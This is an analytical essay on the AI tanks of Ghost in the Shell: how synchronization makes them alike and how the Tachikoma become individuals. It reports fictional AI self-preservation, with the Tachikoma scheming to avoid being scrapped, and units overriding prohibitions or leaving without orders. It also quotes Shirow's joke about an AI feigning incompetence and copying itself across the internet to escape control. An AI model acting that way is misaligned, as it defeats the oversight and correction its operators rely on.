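# Masamune Shirow's Fuchikoma and AI Individuality in Ghost in the Shell

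## The Fuchikoma in Shirow's manga

The Fuchikoma are small armed tanks with artificial intelligence in *The Ghost in the Shell*, a manga (Japanese comic) that Masamune Shirow published in 1989 and 1990. Each one looks somewhat like a spider and has room for a single pilot, but it can also drive, fight and talk with nobody inside. The tanks belong to Section 9, a Japanese government security unit in a near future where many people have computer implants in their brains. Off duty they behave like inquisitive children. Section 9 regularly merges their memories, which keeps them similar. In 2002 Kenji Kamiyama's television series *Stand Alone Complex* replaced them with a redesigned tank, the Tachikoma, whose units become different from one another despite the merging. The original Fuchikoma returned in a 2026 television series.

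### Shirow, Section 9 and the "ghost"

Masamune Shirow is the pen name of Masanori Oda, born in 1961, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Shirow Masamune*. Shirow wrote about robots and androids from the start. In *Black Magic* (1983), humanoid weapons run amok, and in *Appleseed* (1985), humans live uneasily beside a superior race of androids. Schodt (1998), in *Masamune Shirow*, writes that Shirow had always lived in Kobe, worked without assistants and taught art at a high school for years. Schodt was one of the manga's English translators, and he needed nearly a year to arrange the meeting with Shirow.

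*The Ghost in the Shell* ran in a Kodansha magazine from May 1989 until late 1990 and came out as a book in 1991. Its main Japanese title is *Kōkaku Kidōtai*, roughly "mobile armoured riot police". Shirow supplied it when an editor asked for something flashier, but he had wanted the English title from the beginning. Professor Latinx's *Ghost in the Shell* notes that the English title honours Arthur Koestler's *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967).

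The story opens in 2029. Section 9 handles terrorism and computer crime, often by methods the regular police could not use. Chief Daisuke Aramaki runs it, and Major Motoko Kusanagi, a cyborg whose entire body is artificial, leads its agents in the field. Batou, also a cyborg, is her subordinate, though Shirow wanted him to have an equal presence and to talk to her casually. Togusa is the relative outsider. Shirow needed someone to explain things aloud, since the others are veterans who wouldn't bother. He also made Togusa a bit clumsy.

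In Shirow's manga, machinery can replace nearly every part of a person. The characters call what remains a "ghost," the mind or self that makes someone a person and not only a machine. Kusanagi has a ghost even though her body is artificial.

In the manga, criminals can break into ghosts and copy them. In the chapter "Junk Jungle", a hacker known as the Puppet Master gives a garbage collector false memories of a marriage and a divorce. In "Robot Rondo", a manufacturer copies the ghosts of kidnapped girls into its androids instead of using ordinary AI, and the androids start attacking people. The publisher's blurb for Dark Horse's *Ghost in the Shell #3 (of 8)*, part of the first English edition, says that modeling a robot's consciousness on a human's also copies human hopes and fears. It also warns that robots with artificial personalities might object to being appliances.

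The hardest case is the Puppet Master, a government program that has become self-aware. It claims to be a living being and asks to merge with Kusanagi, who agrees. During the merger, Kusanagi sees the program as an angel, but Nikkei Asia's *AI will not change humans, says “Ghost in the Shell” creator* mentions a note in which Shirow suggests that she may have imagined it.

Shirow writes notes like this throughout the book, using the margins to explain gadgets, characters' motives and his own theories about the soul. There are enough of them to be the subject of a whole article, Kuryaev's *Functions of author's commentaries in the manga "Ghost in the Shell"* (2025). Some of what readers know about how the Fuchikoma tanks work comes from these notes rather than the drawn story.

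### The machine

The Ghost in the Shell Wiki's *Fuchikoma*, a fan-written page, gives the fullest physical description. A Fuchikoma has four legs and two arms, each arm with a three-fingered hand and a machine gun. Its "face" is one large lens with a telescope, a lamp and two smaller sensors around it. Below them is a sort of mouth, usually a grenade launcher and sometimes a Gatling gun.

The tank can walk or drive on wheels that extend from its feet. It climbs walls, works underwater and lowers itself from heights on wires that it releases from its rear, like a spider. It also has thermoptic camouflage, which hides it from both eyes and heat sensors. The units are all white in some chapters and red, grey or olive in others.

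The pilot crouches in a large pod at the rear and controls the machine directly from the nervous system, through cables that run from the pod to sockets in the back of the neck. Shirow explained the cables in Young Magazine's *Original author Shirow Masamune talks about “Ghost in the Shell” #02* (2023), part of a three-part interview. He said that readers had no mobile phones when he drew the manga and found wireless links hard to grasp. He had tried wireless hacking in *Appleseed*, but readers had not understood it, whereas they could see a wire. He put the sockets at the neck because he thought that a connection near the brain would be efficient and would make heat easier to manage, while the folds of the brain would leave little room for power and communications hardware.

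A Fuchikoma can do all of this without a pilot. An agent can climb out and give it an order, which it will carry out by itself. The manga's term for such a vehicle is "think-tank", a tank with its own AI that can act with or without somebody aboard. Fuchikoma are light think-tanks. In "Dumb Barter", Kusanagi and Togusa meet a heavier one that outguns them and their Fuchikoma together, and a colleague has to stop it with an anti-tank rifle.

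The AI runs on what Shirow calls neurochips. According to his notes, these need fresh fluid every two months, so the Fuchikoma in a sense have to eat, although he adds that they are not entirely biological robots. This fits what he told Schodt years later, that robots would come much closer to humans once someone added a component that worked by chemical reactions, such as a new kind of biological computer. Existing robots, he said, showed only that engineers understood human muscle and bone.

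### The mind

The wiki describes the Fuchikoma as childlike, innocent and very curious. They tease their operators in conversation, can override prohibitions, and may play poker with people from other departments in their free time. They also provide much of the manga's comedy and give Shirow a way to express his ideas.

The 2026 television series covers the whole manga, so it is a useful guide to what the Fuchikoma do in particular chapters. Its producer, Kōhei Sakita, told Loveridge (2026), in *Creator Masamune Shirow Trusts Science SARU Team*, that the studio had shown Shirow the script and storyboards. But the series renames the real countries in Shirow's plots, including the Soviet Union and the United States, and compresses several chapters into some episodes, so its dialogue is weaker evidence for Shirow's wording than for the outline of a scene.

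The first Fuchikoma appear in "Super Spartan", the manga's second chapter, in which Section 9 raids an orphanage that brainwashes children. In the televised version, Togusa knocks himself out by driving one into the grating at the end of a sewage pipe, according to *The Ghost in the Shell* (2026), an episode-by-episode review on the blog With Eyes East. The Fuchikoma is just a vehicle in this scene, and the crash is Togusa's mistake.

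The Fuchikoma show more personality in "Phantom Fund", the seventh chapter. They ask Section 9 for natural oil because the synthetic kind has no flavour, and Kusanagi replies only, "Denied." Batou has been giving his own machine natural oil, and she calls him a bonehead for it. During a fight in an underground base, the oil makes his Fuchikoma seize up, and he has to face an armed suit on foot. The Fuchikoma likes something that is bad for it and Batou gives in, much as an indulgent uncle would with a child.

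In a darker moment from the same episode, the rookie agent Yano has died, and a colleague asks the people handling his corpse to treat it with respect. A passing Fuchikoma remarks, as With Eyes East quotes it, "If he's broken, they should just fix him up." The line is funny and rather cold, but the tank isn't being cruel. Broken Fuchikoma go to a workshop, so it treats Yano by the only rule it knows for damaged things, and it seems to have no idea why people would stand quietly around a body.

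The wiki describes another encounter with death, in which a Fuchikoma enters a homicide scene, asks to see the victim's photograph, views it through a link to Batou and is disgusted. If Shirow drew this scene, it makes the Fuchikoma harder to interpret, because the machine's curiosity leads it to react emotionally without being ordered to. However, the wiki cites no chapter for the scene, so it should count as unconfirmed.

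Batou repeatedly shows an attachment to one particular machine. In the 2026 version of "Megatech Machine", he takes his personal Fuchikoma on errands while Kusanagi stays behind to watch the others. She likes having them in a fight but does not trust them much otherwise.

Adapters removed this sort of comedy among the first things they cut. Mamoru Oshii's 1995 film has no Fuchikoma, only a larger, characterless spider tank near the end. Schodt thought the film had lost Shirow's playfulness and "wacky humor" and had become in many ways a different work, more Oshii's than Shirow's. Readers who know only the film may be surprised by how silly the manga can be, and by how much of the silliness comes from its AI.

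With Eyes East finds that silliness a weakness. The review complains that the manga raises startling philosophical problems and then ends them in punchlines, without seeming to care about people. The description is fair, but Shirow said in the last part of the Young Magazine interview that his theme was the sense of wonder in probability and logic, and that he had not pursued emotional payoffs or lessons. In his version of the oil joke, as the 2026 series tells it, spoiling a Fuchikoma jams it, whereas Kamiyama's series made the same oil part of a story about affection and self-awareness.

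### What Shirow has said about his robots

Shirow told Young Magazine in 2023 that the Fuchikoma were his easiest characters to depict: "they sort of move on their own and are a breeze." He explained that most manga characters follow a course that the author and editor have planned in detail. He had learned another method from the manga artist Tetsuya Chiba through a school run by the publisher Kodansha. In this method, the author gives a character a personality and some autonomy, lets it act, and follows where it goes. Shirow said that the Fuchikoma were his only characters of this type.

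This remark is about writing and should not be read as a claim about machine consciousness. It explains why the tanks wander into scenes and comment on matters that don't concern them. Ironically, Shirow gave the most freedom on the page to the characters whose owners in the story work hardest to keep them uniform.

Shirow's method also resembles the Game of Life, a computer program from 1970 in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. A person sets the starting pattern and then only watches, and elaborate moving shapes can develop that nobody drew. When Young Magazine asked in the first part of the same interview what had inspired the manga, Shirow began with this program. He called it a "hands-off" game and said that it had given him the framework for his fictional universe in the 1980s. Sutcliffe, in *The Real Ghost in the Shell*,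 also traces the self-replicating and self-organising machines in Shirow's comics to his early encounter with the program. Shirow did not connect the Game of Life with the Fuchikoma, but in both cases he sets something going and watches what it does.

Shirow told Schodt that he based the tanks' look on spiders because he likes them. He added that engineers had long thought two-legged robots unstable, at least until Honda built one that walked, so most robots had four or six legs. Jumping spiders, which prowl for prey instead of spinning webs, fascinated him most. He said they watch carefully, time their attack and "seem quite intelligent". He thought they were close to robots programmed with a goal, but he also allowed that they might be thinking.

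A Fuchikoma hunts like a spider but chats like the robot cat Doraemon, and its friendliness has a different origin. Shirow told Schodt that the heroes Japanese children first identify with all seem to be robots, such as Doraemon and the robot girl Arare. People therefore grow up thinking of robots as all-powerful friends, he said, and he supposed that his own manga reflected this idea.

Schodt also asked whether robots might one day live in Japan as full members of society. Shirow thought it would be great fun but did not expect to see it. He also questioned whether a robot advanced enough to live with humans as an equal would still be a robot. "Perhaps it's just a human made of different materials," he said, laughing. On this view, "robot" partly means something with a lower standing than humans, so a machine that became their equal would no longer be one. He offered no test for when that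 happens, and went on to the more practical worry of who gets sued when a household robot trips and injures a child.

Shirow returned to the subject in 2025, when Nikkei Asia asked him by email about AI and whether a machine could have a ghost. He doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon, partly because such systems would first have to learn to recognise their own errors. He joked that a machine with a ghost might "feign incompetence" while it improved itself in secret, copied its code across the internet and waited until it could reproduce without human help. In "Megatech Machine", by contrast, the Fuchikoma discuss rebelling against humanity out loud at Section 9's headquarters, with Kusanagi keeping watch.

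## How synchronization keeps the Fuchikoma alike

Section 9 sends its Fuchikoma to different places with different people, so their experiences differ. In the 2026 version of "Phantom Fund", according to With Eyes East, one Fuchikoma looks around a street market, Batou's locks up in the middle of a fight, and another opens fire on Batou by mistake. Machines that learn from experience would gradually become different from one another. Section 9 counters this by regularly merging their memories, a process called synchronization or, in some translations, "parallelization".

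### The nightly merge

According to the Ghost in the Shell Wiki, each Fuchikoma gathers its own experience during the day, and Section 9 synchronizes the units at night or after a mission so that they share it. Each unit then resumes with the experience of the whole group. The wiki doesn't explain how synchronization works or whether a unit can tell its own memories from the ones it received.

According to the wiki, the Fuchikoma synchronize so that the entire group can learn from each unit's experience. After the shooting accident, for example, all of them remember making the mistake by the next morning, though only one of them made it. A squad of human officers would need a debriefing and probably some practice to learn the same lesson. Synchronization would also limit what Section 9 loses when a tank is destroyed, because the other units would already have everything it had learned up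 to the last merge.

There is less evidence that Section 9 also merges the tanks' memories to keep their behaviour uniform, though people often give this as a second purpose. The wiki describes uniformity as a result of the merging, which makes the units "homogenous" in personality as well as experience. It puts that word in quotation marks, perhaps because it comes from a translation of the manga, but gives no page. It is reasonable to infer that Section 9 intends this result, since Kusanagi worries in the manga about how the tanks' AI is developing and has it monitored.

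Sabukaru's *The True Heroes of Ghost in the Shell*, by contrast, describes the tanks as having individual characteristics, though no names or genders. But the article covers the Fuchikoma together with two later machines from the television series, and its description may fit those better.

### An illustration with three units

Suppose Section 9 had only three Fuchikoma, A, B and C, and each learned one new thing a day. This example isn't from the manga. On Monday, A learns that a stairwell is too narrow for a tank, B learns that natural oil has more flavour than synthetic, and C learns that a colleague from another department always bluffs at poker. On Tuesday, A learns a shortcut, B a joke and C the sound of a failing engine.

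| Time | A remembers | B remembers | C remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday evening, before the merge | stairwell | oil | poker |
| Tuesday morning, after the merge | stairwell, oil, poker | stairwell, oil, poker | stairwell, oil, poker |
| Tuesday evening, before the next merge | stairwell, oil, poker, shortcut | stairwell, oil, poker, joke | stairwell, oil, poker, engine |

If three units each learned a different thing every day and merged their memories daily, each would remember thirty things after ten days. Without merging, each would remember only ten, and no two units would have any in common. More generally, *n* units that merge daily would each remember *n* × *d* things after *d* days, instead of *d*.

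The merging also limits how different their memories can become. Just before any merge, A and B each have one memory that the other lacks, whether the scheme has run for a week or a year. The units still diverge every day, but Section 9 removes the difference every night by merging their memories.

Synchronization would not keep their bodies alike. In "Phantom Fund" the Fuchikoma ask for natural oil as a group, although only Batou's is known to be getting it. The others may know about the oil because Batou's machine shared its memory of the taste through synchronization. That is a guess, but it fits how synchronization works. The oil itself stays in Batou's Fuchikoma, so that is the one that jams. The others could remember the jam afterwards, but their own joints would still work.

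The machines also still have different human partners after each nightly merge. Batou returns to the same machine in the morning and spoils it again, while a different unit goes out with someone stricter. Each merge shares the memories of that treatment, but the treatment itself keeps pushing the same machine in the same direction.

Whether this could ever produce individuality, meaning lasting differences in outlook or behaviour, depends on where a Fuchikoma's personality comes from. If personality is just the sum of its memories, identical memories should give identical personalities, as the wiki's account implies. If the hardware matters too, two units might respond differently to the same memories. Their neurochips might age unevenly, for example, though this is speculation. Hideaki Tazaki, in an essay on Kodansha's official *Ghost in the Shell* site, observes that borders between individuals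 persist in Shirow's works even when everything is connected. The Fuchikoma fit this idea awkwardly, because Section 9 erases one of the main borders between them every night.

### The staged rebellion

The manga divides "Megatech Machine" into two chapters. In the first, chapter 4 of the book, subtitled "Revolt of the Robots", the Fuchikoma discuss rebelling against humanity. According to Sabukaru, Kusanagi programs one unit to incite the others to a "revolution against the humans" because she wants to test how reliable the AI is.

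The others talk it over and decide that revolution would be an "absolutely stupid idea". Humans change and clean their parts for them, and they think doing it themselves after a revolution would be too annoying. The Ghost in the Shell Wiki summarizes the argument by stating that the units saw no merit in rebelling.

This reason is self-interested, like a child's decision not to run away from home because no one would do the laundry. Neither account mentions any other kind of reason, such as a Fuchikoma objecting that people would get hurt or that Batou is their friend.

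Since Kusanagi wrote the proposal herself, she can learn only how the tanks respond to it, not whether they would ever come up with it themselves. With Eyes East takes the scene as evidence that the Fuchikoma plot the conquest of mankind when people leave them alone or their software glitches, and concludes that Shirow's childish minds "tend naturally toward uprising" without proper supervision. If the rebellion is a test, the scene doesn't support that conclusion, because Kusanagi scripted everything except the refusal.

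Asian Spaces' *Science SARU's Ghost in the Shell (2026)*, a 2026 review of the new series' first three episodes, also treats the scene as a test. It describes Kusanagi using her cyberbrain, the computerized brain that connects her to other machines, to take over the Fuchikoma and run "ideologically manipulative scenarios" through the group. The reviewer thinks she is trying to rule out a future AI takeover. That is more ambitious than checking reliability, and one conversation among tanks could hardly rule out a takeover.

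Kusanagi needs some such test because the Fuchikoma's AI lacks the safeguards typical of other robots. According to the wiki, this is because they are military hardware. They also have emotions, and Section 9 monitors them for signs of instability. The military explanation may come from Shirow's notes rather than from a character, since a reader comment under the With Eyes East review points out that his running commentary accompanies both "Megatech Machine" chapters. The wiki doesn't distinguish between the two.

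It also doesn't list the missing safeguards. The best-known one in fiction is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. A tank with a machine gun on each arm could not do its job under such a law, because its unit shoots people fairly often. A narrower rule might be possible, such as one against firing on Section 9's own staff, but the Fuchikoma can override prohibitions. Section 9 therefore has to watch them. Their emotions make this more necessary, because their attitude to people might change without anyone altering their program.

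Kusanagi, who checks the tanks for defects, is in a similar position herself. Nicola Kapron points out in *The Horror of Mass Production*, an essay on the manga, that the government owns the bodies of Section 9's cyborgs and would repossess them if they resigned. In chapter 5, right after the staged rebellion, Kusanagi tells a friend she fears that somebody might one day announce the recall of a defective product and take her away.

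The robot attacks in chapter 6, "Robot Rondo", are a separate matter, though the two stories are easy to confuse. In Kapron's account, two kidnapped girls bribed one of their captors to help them put a virus into the prototype androids, because they wanted someone to notice them. Two people died and twelve were wounded. The androids at first seem to have become self-aware and to be rejecting the purpose they were built for, and Dark Horse's blurb for the English issue presents the killings as the possible start of a "general rebellion". Humans were behind both apparent uprisings, since Kusanagi was running a test in one and the girls were calling for help in the other.

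### Sameness as a safeguard

In the manga, Kusanagi relies on monitoring and the staged test. The argument that synchronization itself makes the tanks safer comes from analysis of the manga, as do the objections to it.

The argument has some merit. If all the units start the morning with the same memories, one that behaves strangely by noon will stand out. Its supervisors can also narrow down the cause, which is probably either something that happened to it since the last merge or a problem in its body. Testing takes less work too, because what Kusanagi learns about one freshly merged Fuchikoma should hold, more or less, for all of them, which she could not assume about human recruits.

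But a merge would also copy mistakes. The Fuchikoma that thought someone could repair Yano had drawn a wrong conclusion from its own experience. If all the units share the experience and the conclusion, none of them can correct the others. Tampering would be worse, because if a hacker planted a false memory in one tank, Section 9 itself might copy it to the rest in that evening's merge.

Once that had happened, comparing the tanks would not reveal the fault, because they would all share it. Section 9 would have to catch it before the next merge, so within a day at most on a nightly schedule. More frequent merging would spread useful lessons faster but leave even less time to catch the bad ones. If uniformity is meant to keep the tanks safe, the scheme's two purposes, safety and shared learning, conflict here.

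The staged rebellion raises the same difficulty, because Kusanagi has put a unit programmed to call for revolution among the Fuchikoma, and Section 9 will eventually synchronize them. If that unit were included unchanged, every Fuchikoma might remember both calling for revolution and finding the idea stupid. Presumably Kusanagi removes the programming first or keeps the unit out of the merge, but neither Sabukaru nor the Ghost in the Shell Wiki mentions this.

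Sameness also makes the group's refusal less impressive. When people with different lives all reject a proposal, their agreement is significant because each might have had a reason to accept. The Fuchikoma had the same memories up to their last merge, and presumably much the same reasons, so their unanimous "no" is closer to one opinion repeated several times. It does show that the planted unit could not persuade them, but with some new grievance in the shared memory, they might all say yes.

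In the manga, the Fuchikoma refuse to rebel because they would lose their maintenance, and this reason would worry a careful supervisor most. We can infer that their refusal should last only as long as they need people to maintain them. At present they need people badly, because their neurochips require fresh fluid and a victorious robot army would not last long unless it had learned to change the fluid itself. A workshop staffed by other robots would remove this need, and with it the Fuchikoma's whole case against revolution. Sabukaru ends its retelling with the hope that "this never changes". The scheming machine in Shirow's 2025 joke was waiting for a similar change.

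Kusanagi's test therefore can't show whether a Fuchikoma likes people or likes being cleaned. To find out, she would have to stage the rebellion again, this time with the planted unit promising that robots would do all the maintenance, and see whether the others still thought rebelling was a stupid idea.

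## How the Tachikoma become individuals in the first season of Stand Alone Complex

The Tachikoma in Kamiyama's *Stand Alone Complex* are a new model of tank with the same childlike AI and nightly synchronization as Shirow's Fuchikoma. Much of their story in the first season concerns how they become different from one another. The Fuchikoma may be loyal only to the workshop that cleans them, but the Tachikoma get a chance to show more. By the end of the season they have lost their place at Section 9 and have no orders to obey, yet three of them come back for Batou.

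### A new model

Kamiyama met doubts about including the tanks. In Tamashii Nations' *ROBOT SPIRITS Tachikoma series commercialization commemoration*, a toy maker's interview with him and Shinji Aramaki, his co-director on a later series, he recalled people saying that such a machine would be difficult to do in television animation. He thought the series needed it for its meaning. He said that people at the time tended to imagine AI as a new enemy of humankind, and that he wanted to use the tank to ask whether a ghost and a body can be separated.

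That explains why the series has talking tanks, but not why it replaced the Fuchikoma. The usual explanation is that copyright conflicts kept the studio, Production I.G, from using the Fuchikoma design. An encyclopedia article archived on Kiwix states this and adds that Shirow drew a legally safe equivalent and named it himself. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because Kamiyama gave no legal reason in the interview and an encyclopedia article is weak evidence for such a dispute. Whatever the obstacle was, it no longer applied to the 2026 series, which uses the Fuchikoma again.

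A Tachikoma is blue and about as large as a family car. It has four eyes, three on the head and one under the abdomen, each with three pinholes like the holes in a bowling ball. A Fuchikoma has a single big lens for a face, but the two models otherwise have much the same equipment.

The rounder shape suited Kamiyama, who said that people find almost-human robots unsettling but love the Tachikoma because it is round and cute. He also said that it seems stranger the more human it becomes, and he called it a heroine more than a device. He planned its ending from the start but hid it, so that viewers would take the tanks for pet robots until late in the season. A comic short about the tanks follows each episode, which must have helped maintain that impression.

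Sakiko Tamagawa voices every Tachikoma in the Japanese version, while the English dub uses several actresses. Japanese viewers therefore have to tell the machines apart mostly by what they say and do.

### Batou's favourite and the girl Miki

Section 9 begins the season with nine Tachikoma. Batou picks one as his own, gives it natural oil while the others get synthetic, and refuses to take any other on assignments. His favourite behaves like a hyperactive child and considers itself his personal Tachikoma. Kamiyama took Batou's favouritism from the manga but gave it much larger consequences.

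In episode 12, "Escape From", Batou's Tachikoma switches itself on early one morning and leaves the storage bay to look at the city. It meets a girl named Miki, who is searching for her lost dog, and decides to help her. According to the episode guide Seriesfeed, they find the dog, and along the way the Tachikoma finds a cyberbrain with a ghost inside it for sale in a market and brings it home. The outing is mostly comic but turns serious when the Tachikoma tries to understand sadness and death. By contrast, the Fuchikoma that passes Yano's corpse in the 2026 series only wonders why nobody repaired him.

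Technicians then run long tests to find out why the machine left. *Episode 12*, Production I.G's short summary, describes the Tachikoma as restoring "memories from bits that remain in the body", which may be a clue. The English is rough, and one phrase in a synopsis is weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, the machines are never quite identical after a merge, because each one keeps traces of its own past that synchronization doesn't reach.

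Once Section 9 has synchronized the tanks, all of them remember meeting Miki. In a later episode they argue about which of them actually met her, but they can't settle it because they all have the same memory. Then Batou calls for his Tachikoma, and only one raises its hand. As it leaves with him, it remarks with quiet surprise that it must have been the one that met her.

The tank seems to infer that it was the one that met Miki, rather than remember it, because Batou's Tachikoma met her and it is Batou's Tachikoma. But the others presumably remember being Batou's favourite too, just as they remember the girl and the dog, and they don't raise their hands. The right machine must therefore recognise that Batou means it from something other than the shared memories. This could simply be a serial number, or it could be a habit or something else that remains in the body.

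Other differences are easier to see. One Tachikoma is logical and plays the straight man to Batou's Tachikoma. Another is a little slow and has trouble following when the rest discuss what it means to be alive. A third likes to read paper books through its optical sensors, although it could download the text. The machines start each day with the same memories, so these traits are individuality in the strict sense.

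### Kusanagi withdraws the tanks

In episode 15, "Machines Désirantes", the Tachikoma begin to worry that Section 9 will scrap them. The title refers to the "desiring-machine" of the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. According to Plex's episode listing, their worry starts when Section 9 tests a new sniper device, finds flaws and meets to discuss what to do with it. The French summary on TheTVDB adds that they realise how easily humans get rid of machines that perform badly. In Production I.G's *Episode 15*, a slight change in Kusanagi's manner convinces them that Section 9 will dispose of them.

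The Tachikoma hold their own meeting, where they review incidents from earlier episodes, worry that Kusanagi doesn't appreciate them, and debate life, ghosts, AI and their reason for existing. After a long argument, they agree on what TheTVDB calls a "bizarre scheme to appeal to Kusanagi" and so prevent their removal.

In the manga, Kusanagi had to plant an agitator to get her tanks talking about revolution. The Tachikoma start discussing their future on their own. They are heavily armed and believe their owners are about to get rid of them, but they decide to try to win Kusanagi over.

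It doesn't work, and their talking may even have hurt their case. According to the Criterion Channel's summary of the episode, Kusanagi worries when the AIs begin speaking about their individuality. In Episode Calendar's recap, she worries because the AIs seem to be developing too fast and she doubts that it is safe to keep using them in battle. She had already banned natural oil. Now she calls Batou to a conference and tells him that Section 9 will disarm the tanks and ship them back to the laboratory for analysis. He is unhappy about it but obeys.

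The Major is impatient with the Tachikoma from the start of the season. In episode 2, six of them help to stop a runaway tank built by the company they call their birthplace, and one ends the conversation with "The major gets mad when we chatter." In *Ghost Whispers*, a master's thesis on memory in the series, Jones (2020) takes the line as a first sign of her resistance to the Tachikoma becoming sentient. With Eyes East calls her attitude to them "robo-racism", but treats her distrust of the Fuchikoma as better founded.

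That seems unfair to Kusanagi. One of her tanks left its bay at dawn without orders, carrying a machine gun, and spent the day with a child. Technicians ran extensive tests to look for the reason. A human officer who did the same would at least be disarmed. Kusanagi could believe that the Tachikoma were becoming persons and still not want them in a firefight.

Togusa, who has the fewest artificial parts in the team, takes the simpler view that "they're just machines", and the Tachikoma indignantly accuse him of bigotry. This doesn't refute him, because a machine that talks well enough might protest whether or not it had thoughts or feelings. Batou offers no theory in reply, but he will only take his own Tachikoma on an assignment. If they were just machines of the same model with the same memories, any of them ought to do.

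### Three Tachikoma return

At the laboratory, researchers dismantle some of the tanks for study. They take apart the bookworm's body but presumably keep its AI. Three Tachikoma go to civilian jobs instead. Batou's is still blue, while the other two are now painted yellow and silver.

Meanwhile, Section 9's investigation of a hacker called the Laughing Man has exposed corruption in the ruling party. The government disowns the unit, and a narcotics squad and a naval special force hunt down its members. In the penultimate episode, "Barrage", the three Tachikoma abandon their posts and go to help without orders. The silver one rescues Batou from an armed suit, a two-legged powered exoskeleton, and the attackers immediately destroy it. The blue and yellow ones then sacrifice themselves to save him while he watches from a nearby terrace.

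This is much better evidence of attachment than the Fuchikoma's refusal to rebel. If the Tachikoma had cared only about their own maintenance, they would have stayed safely at work rather than risk being destroyed.

The three tanks' sacrifice for Batou is weaker evidence of individuality. Jones links it to the idea behind the series' title, a "stand alone complex", in which many people independently have the same idea. The main example is the Laughing Man's copycats, who commit crimes in his name without his involvement. The term fits the tanks only loosely, because Section 9 had repeatedly merged their memories before it withdrew them, so their choices were hardly independent. The yellow and silver tanks had never been Batou's favourites, but they would have remembered his kindness as if they had been. Synchronization may have given all three the same reason to die for him. If one had decided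 to stay at its job, that would have been stronger evidence that they were different from each other.

### Oil, affection and curiosity

In the series, the natural oil dissolves some of the proteins in the neurochip that runs the AI of Batou's Tachikoma, which causes the odd behaviour that begins to look like a mind of its own. With Eyes East suggests of the jammed Fuchikoma in the 2026 series that "maybe that's all the payoff we ever needed". Kamiyama kept the joke's premise but used the fault to start the Tachikoma's development into individuals.

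The natural oil explains why Batou's machine wandered off. It explains the bookworm less well, since that unit had only synthetic oil. Synchronization could have spread the effects, because a damaged chip leads one tank into unusual experiences, such as a day with Miki, and the merge then gives those experiences to all of them. But shared experiences would not explain why the Tachikoma become strange in different ways. Banning the oil did not satisfy Kusanagi either, as she later withdrew every unit, including those that had never had any.

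The oil is also a present. Jones counts it among the things that tie Batou to his former self, along with the weights he lifts even though exercise can't improve an artificial body. On this reading, the oil means more to Batou than to the tank. Still, Batou gives a good deal of attention along with the oil, always to the same Tachikoma.

Only one Tachikoma receives both natural oil and Batou's affection, so the story doesn't show which matters more. To separate their effects, Section 9 would have to give natural oil to a Tachikoma that nobody much liked, and Batou would have to dote on one that ran on synthetic oil.

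In the last episode of the season, the characters arrive at another answer, that the Tachikoma's curiosity lets them differ from each other. This answer applies to the whole group, including the bookworm. But all of them are curious, and a quality they share can't by itself explain their differences. It could, however, magnify small accidents. One Tachikoma happens to be near a book and picks it up, another notices something in the street, and the more curious they are, the further each will follow what it has found. By the next morning they all remember both the book and the street, so for one of them to keep reading, some other difference between them has to last overnight.

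### Angels and paper books

Tazaki (2024), in *This Is My Body*, looks for this difference in the tanks' bodies and draws on medieval theology. In that tradition, a physical thing combines form, such as the general shape of a dog, with matter, the particular stuff a dog is made of. Two dogs of the same breed share a form but are separate dogs because they are made of different matter. Angels are pure intellects with no matter to distinguish them, so Thomas Aquinas, whose *Summa* Tazaki lists as a source, concluded that no two angels could belong to the same species.

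Angels also don't need to learn, because they have no bodies. A human has to calculate the hundred-millionth digit of pi, but an angel would simply know it. Tazaki thinks merged Tachikoma come close to this condition. They can download data and pass it to each other without loss, and synchronization erases the differences that came from having separate bodies. That is why they can't tell which of them met Miki.

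The bookworm Tachikoma breaks the pattern by reading books on paper. A download delivers a book all at once, but reading on paper takes time and requires the machine to use its own sensors on a physical object. Tazaki argues that this slow, physical learning makes the Tachikoma individuals again, despite repeated synchronization.

Tazaki's argument fits the bookworm well but Batou's Tachikoma less well. The day with Miki was also slow and physical, yet all the Tachikoma received the memory of it when they merged. The bookworm's hours of reading should be shared in the same way, so the next morning every Tachikoma should remember enjoying a paper book. Tazaki explains how a difference could arise during the day, but not why only one Tachikoma goes back to the books.

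The quarrel over Miki suggests that the synchronized Tachikoma have at least the beginnings of a sense of being unique individuals, although Tazaki says they have none. If they had no interest in being individuals, they could have ignored the question of which one met her. Tazaki describes people in the series who can no longer tell their own memories from copies, and who respond by insisting that they are the real, original Laughing Man. The Tachikoma do something similar, though more cheerfully, when they argue over who met the girl.

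Jones suggests that the differences last because each Tachikoma's "lived memories" overpowered the ones it received digitally, so that a distinct personality developed even though all the memories were in sync. This is hard to accept as a claim about what the machines can recall, because Batou's Tachikoma did not know that it was the one who met Miki until Batou called for it. If its own memory had been stronger than the copies, it should have won the argument at once.

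It works better as a claim about behaviour. A person may be nervous around dogs because of a bite in early childhood that they no longer remember. Similarly, a Tachikoma's own experiences might leave habits in its body that the merge doesn't copy, and these could affect how it acts even when it can't say which memories are its own.

If so, the explanations are compatible. The oil disturbed one neurochip, Batou kept treating the same machine as special, and curiosity led the others towards interests of their own. Their bodies preserved enough of these differences for them to survive the nightly merge. None of these explanations would be sufficient alone. The one about the body is the least certain, since it depends on a phrase in the studio's synopsis and on one Tachikoma knowing when to raise its hand.

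## What later series changed, from 2nd GIG to 2026

In *2nd GIG*, the second season of *Stand Alone Complex*, Section 9 stops trying to keep its tanks alike. Kusanagi had withdrawn the Tachikoma because their AI worried her, and three of them then died saving Batou. When the tanks return, she lets them keep their personalities. The 2026 series returns to Shirow's Fuchikoma, who never develop lasting individual personalities.

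### Limited synchronization

Technicians restore the Tachikoma from the laboratory's backups, upgrade their AI and load it into a new fleet. The compulsory merging now covers only essential data. The tanks can still choose to share other information, and even sensations.

If units A, B and C from the earlier illustration worked under this rule, A's discovery that a stairwell is too narrow would presumably count as essential, since another tank might get stuck there. C's knowledge of who bluffs at poker would not, so C could keep using it to win and choose when to tell the others. The day with Miki is harder to classify. It taught a Tachikoma something about death, which may be useful to a machine that works among soldiers, but it was also a private outing.

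In the first season, the Tachikomas merged all their memories every night, and each tank's character had to survive the merge. In *2nd GIG* the merge leaves out most memories, so lasting differences between tanks are much easier to explain. These differences also make the tanks harder for Section 9 to supervise. Kusanagi now learns less about the other units by testing one Tachikoma, and a tank's odd behavior may just be part of its character. On the other hand, if a hacker plants a false memory in one tank, it might not spread to the others, provided that it doesn't count as essential and get merged.

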